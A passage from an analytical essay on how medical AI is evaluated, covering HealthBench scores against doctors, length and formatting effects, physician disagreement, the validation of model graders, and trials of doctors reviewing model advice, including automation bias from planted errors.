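| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.9 |

By August, a general model with no special clinical workspace scored ten points higher than the doctors, and a small one matched their score.

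The position of GPT-5.5 Instant is odd because two months earlier OpenAI had reported that physicians rated its answers above those of other physicians. For that comparison, doctors replied to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared their replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses for accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness with health decisions. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the doctors and the older models. It also found fewer of some failures in the model's answers, such as missing a red flag or ignoring what care is available locally. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that the model scored highest on instruction following, at 89.9%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe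 the panel as blinded, so in that respect this is weaker evidence than the Med-PaLM 2 rankings.

GPT-5.5 Instant did better than doctors with OpenAI's June panel and worse than them on OpenAI's HealthBench Professional. These results are compatible. The panel read replies to representative conversations, while HealthBench Professional consists of clinicians' questions and contains a disproportionate number of difficult ones. A model could easily write better replies than doctors to ordinary questions and worse replies than specialists to hard questions in their own field. But OpenAI also changed the method of marking, from a panel's comparison of whole answers to a rubric, and it's hard to know how much of the reversal is due to that change.

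### What length and layout are worth

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. The company ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness and measured how the scores rose with length. On HealthBench Professional, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2,894 characters and had a raw score of 56.6. The extra 894 characters lowered its score by 2.6 points, to the 54.0 in the table.

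At this rate, ChatGPT for Clinicians' answers would have to be about 5,200 characters longer than the doctors' for length alone to explain its 15.3-point lead. GPT-5.6 Sol's whole answers averaged little more than half that length. Length therefore can't plausibly explain the full lead, and according to *InclusionMed*, the benchmark's scoring procedure already includes the adjustment for length. Length could more easily explain the plain GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead, since 1,500 extra characters would add that much. On the original HealthBench the rate is twice as high, at 2.99 points per 500 characters, so length could have mattered more in the 2025 comparison.

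The length correction is less reliable for comparing models with doctors, because it is based on how much extra text adds to the scores of OpenAI's models. Nobody has published a similar estimate for doctors, whose extra paragraphs may add a vital warning or nothing useful. The correction also can't separate useful length from padding. If a model's answers are longer because they contain more of what patients need, taking points off for length understates how good they are.

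Raters who compare answers by eye also respond to formatting. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025) describes a website where clinicians put their own medical questions to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. In under two months, more than 300 clinicians recorded over 1,200 preferences among 11 models. The researchers ranked the models with the same kind of formula that turns preference labels into reward-model scores, and included terms for length and formatting. Bold text and lists were significant predictors of clinicians' preferences in this analysis, but length was not, even though longer answers won more often. When clinicians gave a reason for their choice, the most common was depth and detail (32%).

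If bold type wins votes, some of the labels reflect formatting rather than medical quality, and a reward model trained on them will reward formatting too. This matters more as models improve, because when two answers are equally sound, formatting may be the only difference a rater notices. Stanford HAI also found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini did no better than many non-reasoning models. The extra reasoning may have added little to answers to these questions, or clinicians may not have noticed what it added.

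Style can't explain everything, though. OpenAI took 355 examples for which three doctors had independently named the correct sources, and The Decoder reports that ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human doctors did. Formatting doesn't affect whether an answer cites the right paper. Counting correct citations is narrower than rating overall quality, but it comes closer to measuring correctness.

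### Who chose the questions and who ran the test

About a third of the cases in HealthBench Professional came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI gave the hardest conversations 3.5 times their natural share. This selection probably makes it harder for a model to beat the doctors, even though the doctors also had to answer the harder questions. If a doctor and a model each answered 90% of questions well but failed on different ones, the model would score zero and the doctor 100% on a test made up only of the model's failures. The actual selection is much milder, and it handicaps a newer model less because that model may not share the weaknesses of the one the doctors were probing.

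Because of the selection, the scores cannot be read as rates. The doctors' score of 43.7 does not mean that they get fewer than half of their patients' problems right, and ChatGPT for Clinicians' score of 59.0 does not show how often it gives good advice in ordinary use.

OpenAI designed both HealthBench tests and tested its own models on them. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that reviewers of *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper in Nature Medicine, objected to this. The first version of the paper had used HealthBench to compare general models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, with clinical tools, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only grader. One reviewer called the arrangement circular because the same company had shaped the questions, the grading and one of the leading models. This matters even if no one cheats,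 because a test can't reveal a model's failure on something that is missing from both the training criteria and the test.

The researchers responded with a test that no developer controlled. They collected 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, had asked its private GPT service during routine care. Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the three general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, while two clinical tools and Google's AI Overview averaged between 3.17 and 3.27. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, which matches HealthBench's ranking. This is good evidence that HealthBench's ranking of AI systems doesn't just reflect who built the benchmark. The new test adds no evidence about how the models compare with doctors, since no doctor wrote answers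 for it.

Presentation affected the ratings even here. OpenEvidence, one of the clinical tools, averaged 3.24 overall but only 2.84 for clarity. In the second round, a reviewer suggested matching the length or format of answers across the systems, which the researchers had not done.

Public test questions raise a further doubt because they may have been in a model's training text. MedQA, on which Bruce reported a perfect score, and both versions of HealthBench are public. Singhal and colleagues looked for the questions from nine multiple-choice sets in the text Google had used to train Med-PaLM 2's underlying model. They found matching text for only 0.9% of MedQA questions but for 48% of those in a genetics set. The effect on scores was small, with Med-PaLM 2 doing significantly better on the matching questions in only one set, by 4.6 percentage points. A developer can repeat this check on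 a newer model, but outsiders can't when the training text is secret.

Memorisation is less of a threat to free-text tests than to multiple-choice tests because there is no single correct letter to memorise, though a model could still learn the published criteria. The NYU Langone questions were new, and the results agreed with HealthBench, so leakage is less likely to explain the general models' lead. Artificial Analysis tests models independently on a larger scale. Its *Healthcare & Medical Index* combines six evaluations that the company runs itself, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 58. But the index compares models only with each other. An outside group checking OpenAI's figure of 43.7 would have to recruit specialists and pay them to write hundreds of answers.

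### Doctors writing like chatbots

Doctors seldom answer a stranger's question in several careful paragraphs, as models do every day. OpenAI acknowledged when it released HealthBench that this difference limits the comparison between their answers. In *WHBench*, a panel of experts that included gynaecologists, surgeons and fertility nurses wrote answers averaging 94 words, while typical models write 200 to 500.

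A doctor who writes 94 words has usually left things out on purpose. A specialist who tells a man on warfarin to ring the clinic before his first dose may assume that the clinic will explain the signs of bleeding. That is a reasonable way to look after a patient, but the answer loses marks under a rubric with three points for warning signs. If the man never rings, the omission matters and the rubric was right to penalise it. A doctor's low score can therefore reflect ignorance, brevity or confidence in the rest of the health service. Only ignorance means that the doctor could not have judged the model's fuller answer.

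Doctors often rate models' answers above those their colleagues write, but these ratings do not show that doctors cannot find faults in the models' answers. Checking can be easier than answering, so a doctor who would not have thought to list the warning signs may still recognise a correct list.

The objection only partly applies to HealthBench Professional, because its tasks include writing documents and advising colleagues, which clinicians do at work, and the doctors answered within their own specialties. It is probably the fairest of these comparisons in this respect, and the doctors still did worse than several models.

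Asking questions is a central skill in a consultation, but it is harder to compare in writing. Singhal and colleagues note that when someone describes worrying symptoms, the best reply may be to ask for more information instead of listing every possible cause. The physicians on OpenAI's June panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for needed context less often than the doctors did. This may not reflect how often doctors ask in a clinic, because a doctor who writes a single reply for a study knows the patient won't answer.

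## How far doctors, and model graders, agree with one another

HealthBench relies on GPT-4.1 to judge, as a physician would, whether an answer meets a criterion. But physicians often disagree about the same answer. One may think a reply to a patient on warfarin explains the bleeding risk clearly enough, while another does not. These disagreements limit what a model can learn from doctors' marks. They also set the standard for model graders, because researchers usually check whether a grader agrees with doctors as often as doctors agree with each other.

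### How often physicians give the same mark

OpenAI released the individual physician judgements it had used to check HealthBench's grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement is a yes or no on whether an answer in a conversation meets one criterion, and judgements of the same answer on the same criterion belong to one case. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

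Agreement on more than three-quarters of cases sounds good, but much of it could arise by chance. The physicians said yes 77% of the time. Two people who said yes at that rate without reading anything would agree on about 65% of cases. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

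Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The HealthBench figures give a kappa of roughly 0.36, so the physicians' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

Doctors also disagree about diagnoses. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% for atypia, a borderline category between harmless and cancerous. Radiologists disagree in about 30% to 40% of readings. In field trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, kappa for major depression was 0.28, even though the clinicians had structured criteria. These figures are on different scales, so we can't use them to rank the specialties, but they make it unlikely that the disagreement comes from some peculiarity of chatbot answers.

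### Why they disagree

Little of the disagreement between doctors comes from some being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in marks among its possible sources. The doctor's general strictness accounted for 2.4%, and the criterion for 15.8%, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of the seven most extreme doctors lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

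The 81.8% includes real differences between answers, such as whether a reply gives the bleeding warning, as well as disagreement between doctors, though Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as noise in doctors' judgement. A kappa of 0.36 implies that two doctors' marks on the same case share about 36% of their variation. The criterion accounts for about 16 of those 36 points, which leaves 20 for differences between answers that both doctors noticed. Roughly 60% of the variation is then left for doctors reacting differently to the same case.

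Physicians disagreed most on borderline answers. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases where answers earned a yes almost every time, compared with 38.5% where answers earned a yes less than half the time. Part of this difference arises because the same marks define both the quality of an answer and the disagreement about it. After a correction for that overlap, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. It suggests that a better model could raise agreement on a fixed checklist simply because more of its answers would clearly pass, which would make the marks less useful for identifying the best answers.

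The most useful finding concerns missing information. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| True medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

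The man on warfarin doesn't say whether his last blood test was normal or whether he has bled before. A doctor who pictures a stable patient may accept a reply that a doctor who pictures a frail one would fail. True medical uncertainty doesn't cause this kind of disagreement, probably because doctors can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should make this clear.

Even so, these labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Nothing else Borgohain and Mariathas tried explained much more. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably, and a program given the full text of each case could not predict where doctors would disagree.

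The main weakness of the data is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. When two doctors disagree, there is no majority, and no way to tell whether one of them made a mistake or doctors in general would disagree about the question. Agreement between two doctors is also weak evidence of consensus. If 30% of all doctors would fail an answer, two picked at random would still give it the same mark 58% of the time. The 22.5% figure therefore understates how many cases are open to dispute.

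No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion between physicians from inconsistency in each physician's own marking. That inconsistency could be large. In another pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reviewed the same atypia slides again repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### How researchers check a model grader

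Researchers validate a model grader by having it and clinicians mark the same answers separately, then comparing its agreement with the clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with each other. In HealthBench's own check, both levels of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%.

These percentages are lower than the physicians' raw agreement of 77.5% because OpenAI used a stricter measure, macro F1, which gives equal weight to recognising answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't. A grader that marked every criterion as met would match about 77% of physicians' marks but have a macro F1 of only about 44%. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact ranges as 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians and 0.572 to 0.706 between the model and physicians.

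*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), whose result researchers often cite alongside HealthBench's, used a jury of three models to score answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Twenty clinicians scored 56 of the same answers, with at least two clinicians per answer. The paper measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters place the same answers high and low, and near 0 when their scores are unrelated. The correlation was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians, and averaged 0.43 between pairs of clinicians.

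| Answers | Model jury | Text-similarity program | Pairs of clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes of consultations (31) | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Answers to patients' questions (25) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| All (56) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The third column is a reason for caution about the second. A program that only measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text also scored higher than the clinicians, but that would not justify replacing them with it. The 95% interval for the jury ran from 0.10 to 0.69, so the data don't show that the jury did better than either the clinicians or the program.

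The comparison also favoured the jury. Bedi and colleagues compared the jury with the average of the clinicians who had rated an answer, but compared clinicians with each other one at a time. An average varies less than a single rating, so it is easier to agree with. By a rough calculation, one clinician compared with the average of two colleagues would have scored about 0.5, slightly higher than the jury.

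Graders do better on narrow tasks with explicit categories. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader sorted responses to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and matched the physicians' classification 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion.

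Many studies do little to check their model graders. Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies that used model graders. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the rest had a median of three. Of all 49 studies, 36 did not test for bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for whichever answer came first. None examined whether a grader stayed reliable over time.

A larger review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), found better results, but its comparisons drew on only a few of the 134 studies it covered. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, and kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across 10. The choice of reference can matter as much as the grader. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so whether it looks good or poor depends on which figure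 the developer reports.

### What agreement can hide

Suppose a doctor marks 80% of answers correctly on a yes/no criterion, and a grader gives the same mark as the doctor 76% of the time. The grader's accuracy could be anywhere from 56%, if it repeats all the doctor's mistakes and adds its own, to 96%, if it marks all those answers correctly but gets a few others wrong.

A grader that agreed with this doctor 90% of the time would have to share at least half of the doctor's mistakes. A worse grader can therefore get the highest score, as also happens with models when a doctor's answers serve as the answer key.

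HealthBench's result therefore has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4.1 may understand the criteria as well as a typical physician does, or it may have learned physicians' habits, including the bad ones, and the agreement figures don't show which. Li, Akhtar and colleagues describe a related problem that they call shared ignorance. If a grader and the model it marks learned from the same text, the grader may fail to detect the model's errors and so not penalise them. Of their 49 studies, 27 used only OpenAI's GPT models as graders.

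When graders disagree, the best way to find out who is right is to have someone else investigate. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) did this with chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers marked factual errors in each section of an answer, and GPT-5 then checked the same sections. Where the human annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, medical experts and professional fact-checkers decided who was right.

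GPT-5 appeared to perform very badly when judged against the first annotators. On sections where they all agreed, they had marked only 2% of the errors it flagged. After the adjudicators' rulings, 90% of its flags counted as correct. The first annotators had each caught only about a fifth of the errors that the adjudicators upheld, with poor results in all three groups of annotators. GPT-5 caught 71% by the medical experts' rulings and 80% by the fact-checkers'. Validating GPT-5 by its agreement with the first annotators would therefore have led to rejecting it, even though it was better at finding errors than they were.

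These percentages probably overstate GPT-5's performance somewhat. The adjudicators read its comments before giving their final rulings, and a comment could have persuaded an expert who had at first seen no error. GPT-5 also helped choose which sections they examined. When Cecil and Freedman ran the grader again without sending the new results to adjudicators, its scores fell, though it still found far more errors than a single annotator.

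Other studies found that model graders were wrong when they disagreed with doctors. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations, which creates the kind of case on which physicians disagree most. Four models replied, and the same four then judged whether each reply acknowledged the missing information or answered confidently anyway. On a sample of 50 replies, the model graders approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%.

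The model graders agreed with each other more closely across all the replies (a kappa of 0.65) than the two clinicians did on the sample (0.47). This agreement did not ensure that the graders were right, since the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four graders approved. The sample is small, though, and some of the shortened messages were still answerable.

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run itself, as graders of German clinical documents. Replacing the expert panel with a well-matched grader changed 57.2% of ratings and the result of 41.7% of comparisons between two texts. In a separate test, the grader that was best at finding errors missed about 10% of those that experts had called major or critical.

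Pakull and colleagues also report that the graders' ratings diverged most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous. However, their measure of divergence gives any deviation more weight when experts agree, and the plain average error was slightly smaller on the unanimous items.

Afrasyab's study and the one by Pakull and colleagues both treat the clinicians as correct, so neither could have detected a grader that was right when the clinicians were wrong. Pakull and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. They showed each grader the same pairs of discharge summaries in both orders, and the graders changed their vote on 17% to 34% of pairs. A grader that prefers a summary only because it came first is making a mistake, whatever the experts think. Such tests remain useful after a model surpasses its raters, but they detect only inconsistency, so a grader that makes the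 same medical error every time will pass.

### What better information, adjudication and panels can recover

Supplying missing facts is probably the easiest way to improve agreement. If physicians had disagreed on the cases with missing context only as often as on those with no uncertainty, disagreement across the 8,526 labelled cases would have fallen from about 19% to 13%, or by almost a third. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that missing context caused the whole difference. Even so, the finding looks more useful than the 3.4% of variation it explains would suggest.

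Real patients leave things out, and noticing this is part of giving good advice. If developers fill every gap in the test conversations, physicians will agree more often, but the conversations will be unlike most that models face. It might be better to keep the patient's message as it is and tell the physicians how a good reply should handle the gap, for example whether it must ask about recent blood tests before advising. HealthBench's criteria on seeking context had the highest disagreement of any group, at 30.0%, so they could be clearer.

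Adjudication means sending a disagreement to another judge. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist reviewed the questions on which two annotators disagreed. The haematologist saw both answers and the evidence each annotator had selected from the patient's record, and could adopt either answer or write a new one. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a more selective method for a benchmark of clinical risk scores. The researchers ranked the existing labels by how far they differed from recomputed ones, and physicians recalculated 50 of the most disputed scores from scratch.

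These adjudicators could consult a record or apply a formula rather than just add another opinion. Those judging health advice often have less to check it against. In Cecil and Freedman's study, pairs of medical experts who ruled on the same section agreed 81% of the time, but mainly because they upheld nearly every suspected error. Corrected for chance, their agreement was close to zero. In 12% of their initial judgements, the experts said they needed to do more research first.

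HealthBench has about 6,600 cases in which two physicians disagreed. Adjudicating just these, with one extra judgement each, would add only 11% to the physicians' work. But it would miss every case in which both physicians made the same mistake, and those cases matter most once models surpass their raters.

A model grader can help find errors that human reviewers miss if researchers treat its marks as suspicions to investigate. Cecil and Freedman sent adjudicators 389 sections that only GPT-5 had flagged. They also tried the method on an existing dataset of answers about pregnancy and mental health, where medical experts upheld 78% of the errors that GPT-5 had flagged but the original annotators hadn't. Some of these were trivial or outside the original annotators' scope, but others could have harmed a patient, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis. *Artificial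 Authority* describes another case, in which a grader flagged an answer that wrongly included drugs that don't treat asthma, an error human reviewers had missed. A doctor can confirm an error like that in a minute once someone has pointed it out.

Using a panel reduces the effect of mistakes that individual doctors make at random. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) used the majority vote of seven physicians as the reference for whether a clinical summary contained particular facts. A jury of ten models agreed with the panel with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence intervals overlap, but a good jury of models may well predict the panel's conclusions more reliably than a single doctor does. Such a jury is therefore a reasonable substitute for one physician on this narrow task, but the result doesn't show that it could replace the panel, which supplied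 the reference answers.

When most of a panel makes the same mistake, specialists are needed instead, but the HealthBench data provide little evidence of how much they help. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians who marked cases in their own specialty disagreed less, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had marked. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because specialists who notice a subtle error that generalists miss would increase disagreement while making the marks more accurate.

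## Trials of doctors checking a model's advice

In trials of AI assistance, doctors read a model's advice and then give their own answer, which researchers mark against a rubric, a known diagnosis or an exam key. Unlike doctors who only rate a model's answers, these doctors have to accept the advice, change it or reject it, and oversight depends on how well they choose.

### What each comparison can show

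Most of these trials use vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient. Doctors may answer unaided, with their usual reference works, or with a model's help, and the model may also answer alone. In some trials, researchers plant errors in the model's advice, such as saying that a short course of metronidazole is safe for a patient on warfarin, and count how many doctors accept them.

| Comparison | What it measures |
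|---|---|
| Doctor with model against doctor alone | Whether the model helps the doctor |
| Doctor with model against model alone | Whether the doctor adds anything to the model |
| Sound advice against advice with planted errors | How far doctors follow the model when it is wrong |

Suppose doctors score 70% alone and 80% with a model that scores 90% by itself. A trial with no model-alone condition would show that doctors gained ten points by using the model, but not that they still scored ten points lower than the model alone.

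Even a model-alone score doesn't explain such a loss. Researchers also need to know which cases the model got right and how each doctor responded in each case. In the most informative design, the doctor answers, reads the model's answer and then answers again. Researchers can then count how many of the model's errors doctors corrected and how many of its right answers they overruled. Review helps if the corrections outnumber the right answers overruled.

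When researchers plant errors in a model's advice, they know which advice is wrong without needing a specialist who knows more than the model. This advantage grows as models improve. But people choose the planted errors, and a strong model's own mistakes may be of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

### Doctors with GPT-4

Much of this work responds to *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran in late 2023. They randomly assigned 50 American physicians, about half of them still in specialist training, to use their usual resources either with or without GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six unpublished vignettes based on real patients. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders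 who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers with a rubric.

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources only. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and its estimated lead over the doctors with conventional resources only was 16 points. The confidence interval for that lead was wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the model answered only six cases, three times each.

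Physicians in the trial typed their own questions into a chat window instead of reviewing a finished answer, so the trial can't show that they saw excellent advice and ignored it. Many may never have seen a reply like those that scored 92%. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while 16 of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had never used such a model, had used one only once, or used one less than once a month. The rubric also gave many of its points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, and a doctor short of time may list fewer of them.

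Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve how doctors and the model worked together. They kept the six vignettes and the rubric, but had 70 clinicians paste each whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. The system gave its own assessment, then compared its diagnoses with the clinician's, listing agreements and disagreements with a short critique of each. Some clinicians answered before seeing the model's assessment and others afterwards.

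| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians first, then revised after seeing the model's answer | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the model's answer first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both arrangements clearly helped the clinicians. Neither produced a higher average score than the model alone, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The comparison uses only 30 of the model's answers, and the scoring may have lowered the model's results, because the model proposed seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted only the first three.

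Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the model's view and fell in 8%. In the 58-case analysis from this trial, which Amoei and colleagues cite, the model often repeated the diagnoses of clinicians who had answered before it, so its second opinion wasn't always independent.

*AI Consilium* describes a later randomised trial that found a similar result for treatment decisions. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks and took longer over them than physicians without it, but they did not do better than GPT-4 alone.

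### Forty-six dermatology doctors and CORA

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest data on doctors reviewing a model's answers. The team built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question from the passages it finds, and cites them. In the study with doctors, Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers, wrote the answers.

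Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer unaided. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources and rated whether each source supported that answer, whatever they thought of the answer. Finally, they kept or changed their choice.

With CORA as an aid, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

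The published counts also allow a comparison with CORA's own answers:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| All decisions | 644 | 92 | 736 |
| Physician right after seeing CORA's answer | 577 | 31 | 608 |

CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians, who could see CORA's answers, were right in 608, 36 fewer than if they had always copied CORA.

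If the physicians are treated as reviewers of CORA, they ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where it was wrong (34%) and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right (10%). Review would have broken even if they had overruled only 31 right answers (4.8%), but they overruled more than twice as many. In 61 of the 67 cases, they kept their own wrong answer. In the other six, they first agreed with CORA and then switched to a wrong answer, perhaps by mistake.

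Training CORA on the physicians' final answers would make it worse. In the 98 decisions where only CORA or only the physician's final answer was right, CORA was right 67 times. The physicians' unaided answers would be even worse training data, because CORA was right in 171 of the 219 decisions where only one of the two was right.

Before seeing CORA's answers, the physicians were right on 48 of the 92 questions it got wrong, so someone who always picked the better of the two answers would have been right 94% of the time. But after reading CORA's answers, the physicians abandoned their correct answer on 17 of those 48 questions.

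Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that some of the improvement could come from thinking about a question twice. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because all 110 corrections were on questions that CORA had right, and physicians corrected none of the 44 that they and CORA both had wrong at first. It is unclear whether CORA's answer or the passages it cited contributed more to the improvement, because no group received the passages alone.

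An August 2026 essay in JAMA argues that physicians who correct a better model are likely to make its results worse. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that the essay relies partly on a review of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. In that review, people working with AI did better than people alone when the people were stronger than the AI, but adding a person to check a stronger AI lowered performance. A second review, of 52 clinical studies, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. One of the essay's four authors runs an AI health company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

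A reviewer less accurate than the model could still help if they rarely overruled its right answers, so averages like these don't prove that such review always does harm.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Whether physicians accepted CORA's answer depended heavily on whether they thought its sources supported it. Chanda and colleagues looked separately at cases where CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, and at the reverse:

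| Did the physician think a source supported CORA's answer? | CORA right, physician wrong at first: changed to the right answer | CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed supportive, physicians moved away from their own answer 77% of the time if CORA was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong. That gap could be due to chance, so apparent support nearly removed their ability to tell good advice from bad. A source can seem supportive just because it covers the right subject. For the man on warfarin, a guideline that recommends metronidazole for gum abscesses is genuine and relevant, but it doesn't show that he can take the drug safely.

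When no source seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians kept 23 of their 25 right answers, but the same scepticism led them to keep 33 of their 50 wrong ones. Even in these cases, CORA was right twice as often as the physicians who disagreed with it. If physicians had followed CORA whenever a source seemed to support it and kept their own answer otherwise, they would have been right 84% of the time, slightly more often than they actually were but less often than CORA alone.

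Their judgements of the sources are more useful as a warning. Three physicians rated the sources on 192 of the questions. For 38 of these, the majority found no source that supported CORA's answer, and those 38 questions contained 13 of CORA's 24 errors. A specialist who re-examined only this fifth of the questions would see just over half of the mistakes. About two in three of the flagged answers were right, so replacing them all with the physicians' answers would be a bad idea. A developer could instead have ordinary doctors flag unsupported answers and pay scarcer specialists to check them.

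The harmful effect of citations is less certain than the table suggests. It is based on 48 decisions, and the 95% interval for the 8 of 23 is 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their mind. To separate this possibility from an effect of the citations themselves, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with sources that support the answer, only match its topic, or contradict it.

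### Advice with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

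| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three unaltered cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the flawed cases. The averages also include participants who did not look at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

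The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of the 14-point difference came from the harm of bad advice and how much from losing the help of good advice. Every participant had also received the training, which may have reduced the harm without preventing it. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of this size, since the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), planned for 50 physicians to detect a difference of 8 points. However, three flawed vignettes are a narrow sample of the ways a model can be wrong.

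An earlier mammography study, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

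Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which experienced primary care doctors resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. If that is right, specialists are in the students' position when a model's advice goes beyond what they know.

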